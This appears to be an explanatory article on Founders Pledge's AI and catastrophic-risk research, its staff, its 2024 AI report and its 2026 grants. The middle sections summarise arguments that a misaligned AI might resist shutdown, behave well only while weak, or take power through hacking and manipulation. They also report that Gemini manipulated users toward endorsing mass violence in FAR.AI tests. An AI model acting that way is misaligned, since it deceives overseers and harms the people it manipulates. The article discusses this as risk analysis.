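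## Who does AI risk research at Founders Pledge now?

Sammy Martin appears to do most of the AI risk research at Founders Pledge now. He joined in 2025 and was a Senior Researcher as of November 2026. His team covers all global catastrophic risks and had three listed members in September 2026. The other two were Matt Lerner, who led the programme and has run the research department since July 2021, and Eli Sepulveda, the research assistant, a student who joined in October 2024.

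### After Ruhl

Founders Pledge advertised for a new head of its GCR work at about the time Ruhl started at Open Philanthropy in June 2025. The advertisement, *Cause Area Lead*, had a July deadline and described someone who would set the research agenda, manage two people and run the GCR Fund with Ruhl. So Founders Pledge seems to have expected him to keep helping with the fund after he changed jobs. He may well have done so, because Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* calls him co-lead of the fund for 2025 and part of 2026. It is unclear how much work this involved.

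The new lead was Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist with a doctorate from Oxford. According to Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*, she had been a US diplomat, taught at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service and directed a programme at the US National Academies. In *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, where Founders Pledge reviewed its 2025 work, she wrote as lead that defusing competition between the great powers mattered more than ever, so the strategy did not change when she took over.

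By July 2026, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* listed Lerner as programme lead, with Martin and Sepulveda, and did not mention Prescott. It listed the same three people in September. Prescott's staff page, *Libbie Prescott*, still called her GCR lead in November, but Ruhl's page also kept his old title long after he had taken another job, so the team list is probably better evidence. If so, Prescott led the programme for about a year at most. There is no known announcement that she has left, and she may have another role at the charity, so it would be premature to call her a former researcher.

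### Tom Barnes and the 2024 report

Before Martin arrived, Tom Barnes wrote the charity's main AI report. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Warwick and interned at the research organisation Rethink Priorities before joining in 2021. He also worked part-time for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to support the movement. By his account, the fund's staff shrank to him and an acting chair in late 2023. He left his 2024 secondment to the UK government convinced that governments weren't ready for the dangers of advanced AI.

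Founders Pledge published Barnes's 140-page report that June, and *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* summarizes its argument. Barnes thought that general, highly capable AI was likely within a couple of decades and possible within a few years, and that its risks could be catastrophic. He argued that companies were racing to build it without enough caution, and that governments had too few resources to restrain them and might end up serving the companies' interests. He concluded that donors had to step in. That conclusion needs some extra support, since donors can't fill every gap that governments leave.

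To explain why companies would take too many risks, Barnes compared them with chemical firms that pollute rivers. The firms keep the profits while the public bears most of the harm. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down to be careful may fall behind.

When Founders Pledge posted the report on the EA Forum, one commenter objected that AI developers would die in an AI catastrophe like everyone else, so well-informed developers might have no reason to race. The commenter thought the main problem was ignorance, because nobody can predict the effects of AI over several decades. If the problem is companies shifting risks onto others, something like a tax might help, but if it is ignorance, the world needs more research.

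Sharing the risk doesn't remove the incentive, though. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees can get ahead by skipping a precaution, which adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is one death among its staff and about 8 million deaths worldwide. A company that cares only about its own people might take that risk even if it knew both numbers.

Barnes also argued that developers must specify a good objective and get the AI to adopt it on the first try, because a misaligned AI would expect humans to shut it down and would try to stop them first. The commenter replied that the first general systems would be too weak to overpower humanity, so developers would have many tries and would learn from each one. This is a good reply for weak systems, but it's unclear whether the lessons would still apply to a system strong enough to overpower humanity. If an AI behaves well only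 because it is too weak to get away with anything else, the early tries will look like successes.

Another objection was that Barnes listed ways for an AI to take power, such as hacking, manipulating people and developing new technologies, but left out legal ones. An AI with strange goals could trade and compromise, as people with different goals usually do. But people obey the law partly because none of them can overpower everyone else, and an advanced AI might be able to.

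Barnes recommended that donors fund four kinds of work:

- making the world more resilient if prevention fails, for example with contingency plans and reliable ways to shut AI systems down
- improving governments' capacity to deal with AI
- coordinating the major players
- technical safety research

Alongside the report, Founders Pledge recommended four organisations to cover these areas: FAR.AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Institute for Law and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

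Barnes's role after his secondment is unknown. Founders Pledge still had a staff page for him in June 2026, but it listed nothing after the secondment. A month later he was not on the GCR team list. He may have left or may work on something else there.

### Cooperation between great powers

The GCR programme rests on the view that the world can't develop advanced AI and other transformative technologies safely unless the great powers cooperate. Researchers who have since left Founders Pledge did much to shape that view. When Founders Pledge launched the GCR Fund, it planned to build on its recent research into great power conflict, the subject of Clare's 2021 report. Ruhl's research on limiting a nuclear war after deterrence has failed also led to the fund's largest grant of 2025. The fund gave $400,000 to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute,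 a think tank, to study how to end such a war.

The programme has separate portfolios for great power conflict and nuclear risk, AI, biosecurity, and experimental projects. Its money probably makes the most difference in unofficial diplomacy. Founders Pledge estimates that donors worldwide spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the US. The fund's six diplomacy grants in 2025 came to about $930,000, which would be between roughly a quarter and nearly all of that total.

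### The AI grants of 2026

In Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Martin describes five AI grants totaling $1,164,600. The GCR Fund gave $964,600 and the Founders Pledge community gave $200,000. Martin justifies the grants by arguing that regulators now have the authority to test advanced AI but often lack the means, and that political opponents could dismantle the institutions that do the testing.

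The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, which tests whether AI models will try to persuade people of harmful things. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although Gemini refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI is using the grant to develop manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, which gained powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce the EU's rules on advanced AI.

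Apart Research received $200,000 to do related work for the same office. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, the fund paid its share of both grants in June, weeks before the new powers took effect. The fund acted quickly, but the researchers had little time.

Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations that work on AI policy and biosecurity. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of such groups had to work out their own responses, and some of their public messages contradicted each other. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. The remaining $63,000 paid for a public dashboard that lets people compare test results across models.

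FAR.AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which together received just over half of the money, were on the 2024 list. The recommendations that accompanied Barnes's report may therefore still be influencing grants, though Martin could have reached the same view on his own.

None of the five grants pays for talks between rival powers. They fit the programme's AI portfolio, which includes testing and political advocacy, better than they fit its central idea. The fund returned to diplomacy in October 2026. Founders Pledge lists a $100,000 grant that month for dialogues involving the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab on AI and nuclear risk. Yang says Founders Pledge helped launch that lab in 2022 with $1.86 million.

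### How small this is

Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in grants across its GCR funds in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*. At that rate, it gives away the $1.16 million total of Founders Pledge's five grants in about ten hours. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the $1 billion also covers biosecurity and other work. But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about 31 times as much as all five combined.

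Founders Pledge argues that a small fund is useful because it can move faster than the largest funders, pay for things they find politically awkward, and help new organisations get started. The GCR Fund gave seed funding to launch Global Shield, which campaigns for governments to reduce catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy has given the group $2.32 million. This is consistent with the argument, although Global Shield might have found a first donor elsewhere.

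The grants may be small because of limited staff rather than limited money. The GCR Fund had $7.46 million available in December 2025, after a year in which it received three quarters of all the donations it had ever taken in. It contributed about 13% of that balance to the AI grants made in the first half of 2026. The fund also made other grants, but a team of one senior researcher and one assistant can investigate only a limited number of projects. Hiring another researcher might do more for its AI work than another large donation.

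### Researchers who came from elsewhere

Martin had much more experience of AI when he joined than Clare or Ruhl had when they did. Clare had come to the subject through his work on war. According to Founders Pledge, Martin has a master's degree in AI from Edinburgh and had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, researching how AI might lead to conflict. He held a fellowship on the misuse of AI, and then forecast catastrophic AI risks at the Transformative Futures Institute.

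Founders Pledge has also hired experienced researchers in fields other than AI. Caitlin McGugan, a development economist who works on global health, joined as a Senior Researcher in May 2025. Founders Pledge says she had spent six years at GiveWell and had also worked at Development Innovation Ventures, a USAID programme that funded early-stage ideas. Bettle almost certainly moved in the other direction, from Founders Pledge to GiveWell.

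### Money and former colleagues

Founders Pledge does not appear to have funded GovAI, where Halstead works and Clare is an affiliate. GovAI was not among the organisations Founders Pledge recommended in 2024, the GCR Fund's ten grantees in 2025 or the recipients of the five AI grants in 2026. Founders Pledge may have made an earlier grant, or a member may have donated privately on its advice. In any case, Open Philanthropy is a much larger backer, and gave GovAI nearly $3 million in February 2025.

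Founders Pledge has closer ties to Coefficient Giving, Ruhl's employer. The two work together on biosecurity, which is also Ruhl's field. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also gave Founders Pledge $5.2 million in 2018 (*Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)*) and $1.5 million in 2020 (*Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)*). Founders Pledge's *Latest news* dates a further $4 million to April 2025, two months before Ruhl changed jobs.

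None of this is evidence of favouritism, and the first two grants came before Ruhl joined Founders Pledge. The possible overlap in his jobs matters more, because if he helped to run the GCR Fund into 2026, he was working for two funders in the same field at once. Donors to the fund might reasonably want to know whether he took part in decisions that affected both.

Founders Pledge's published criteria for GCR grants include the strength of the organisation, the difference the money would make and collaboration with "trusted partners". They don't include a rule on conflicts of interest, though Founders Pledge may well have an internal policy. Publishing one would be worthwhile, because in a field this small, grantmakers' trusted partners will often include former colleagues.
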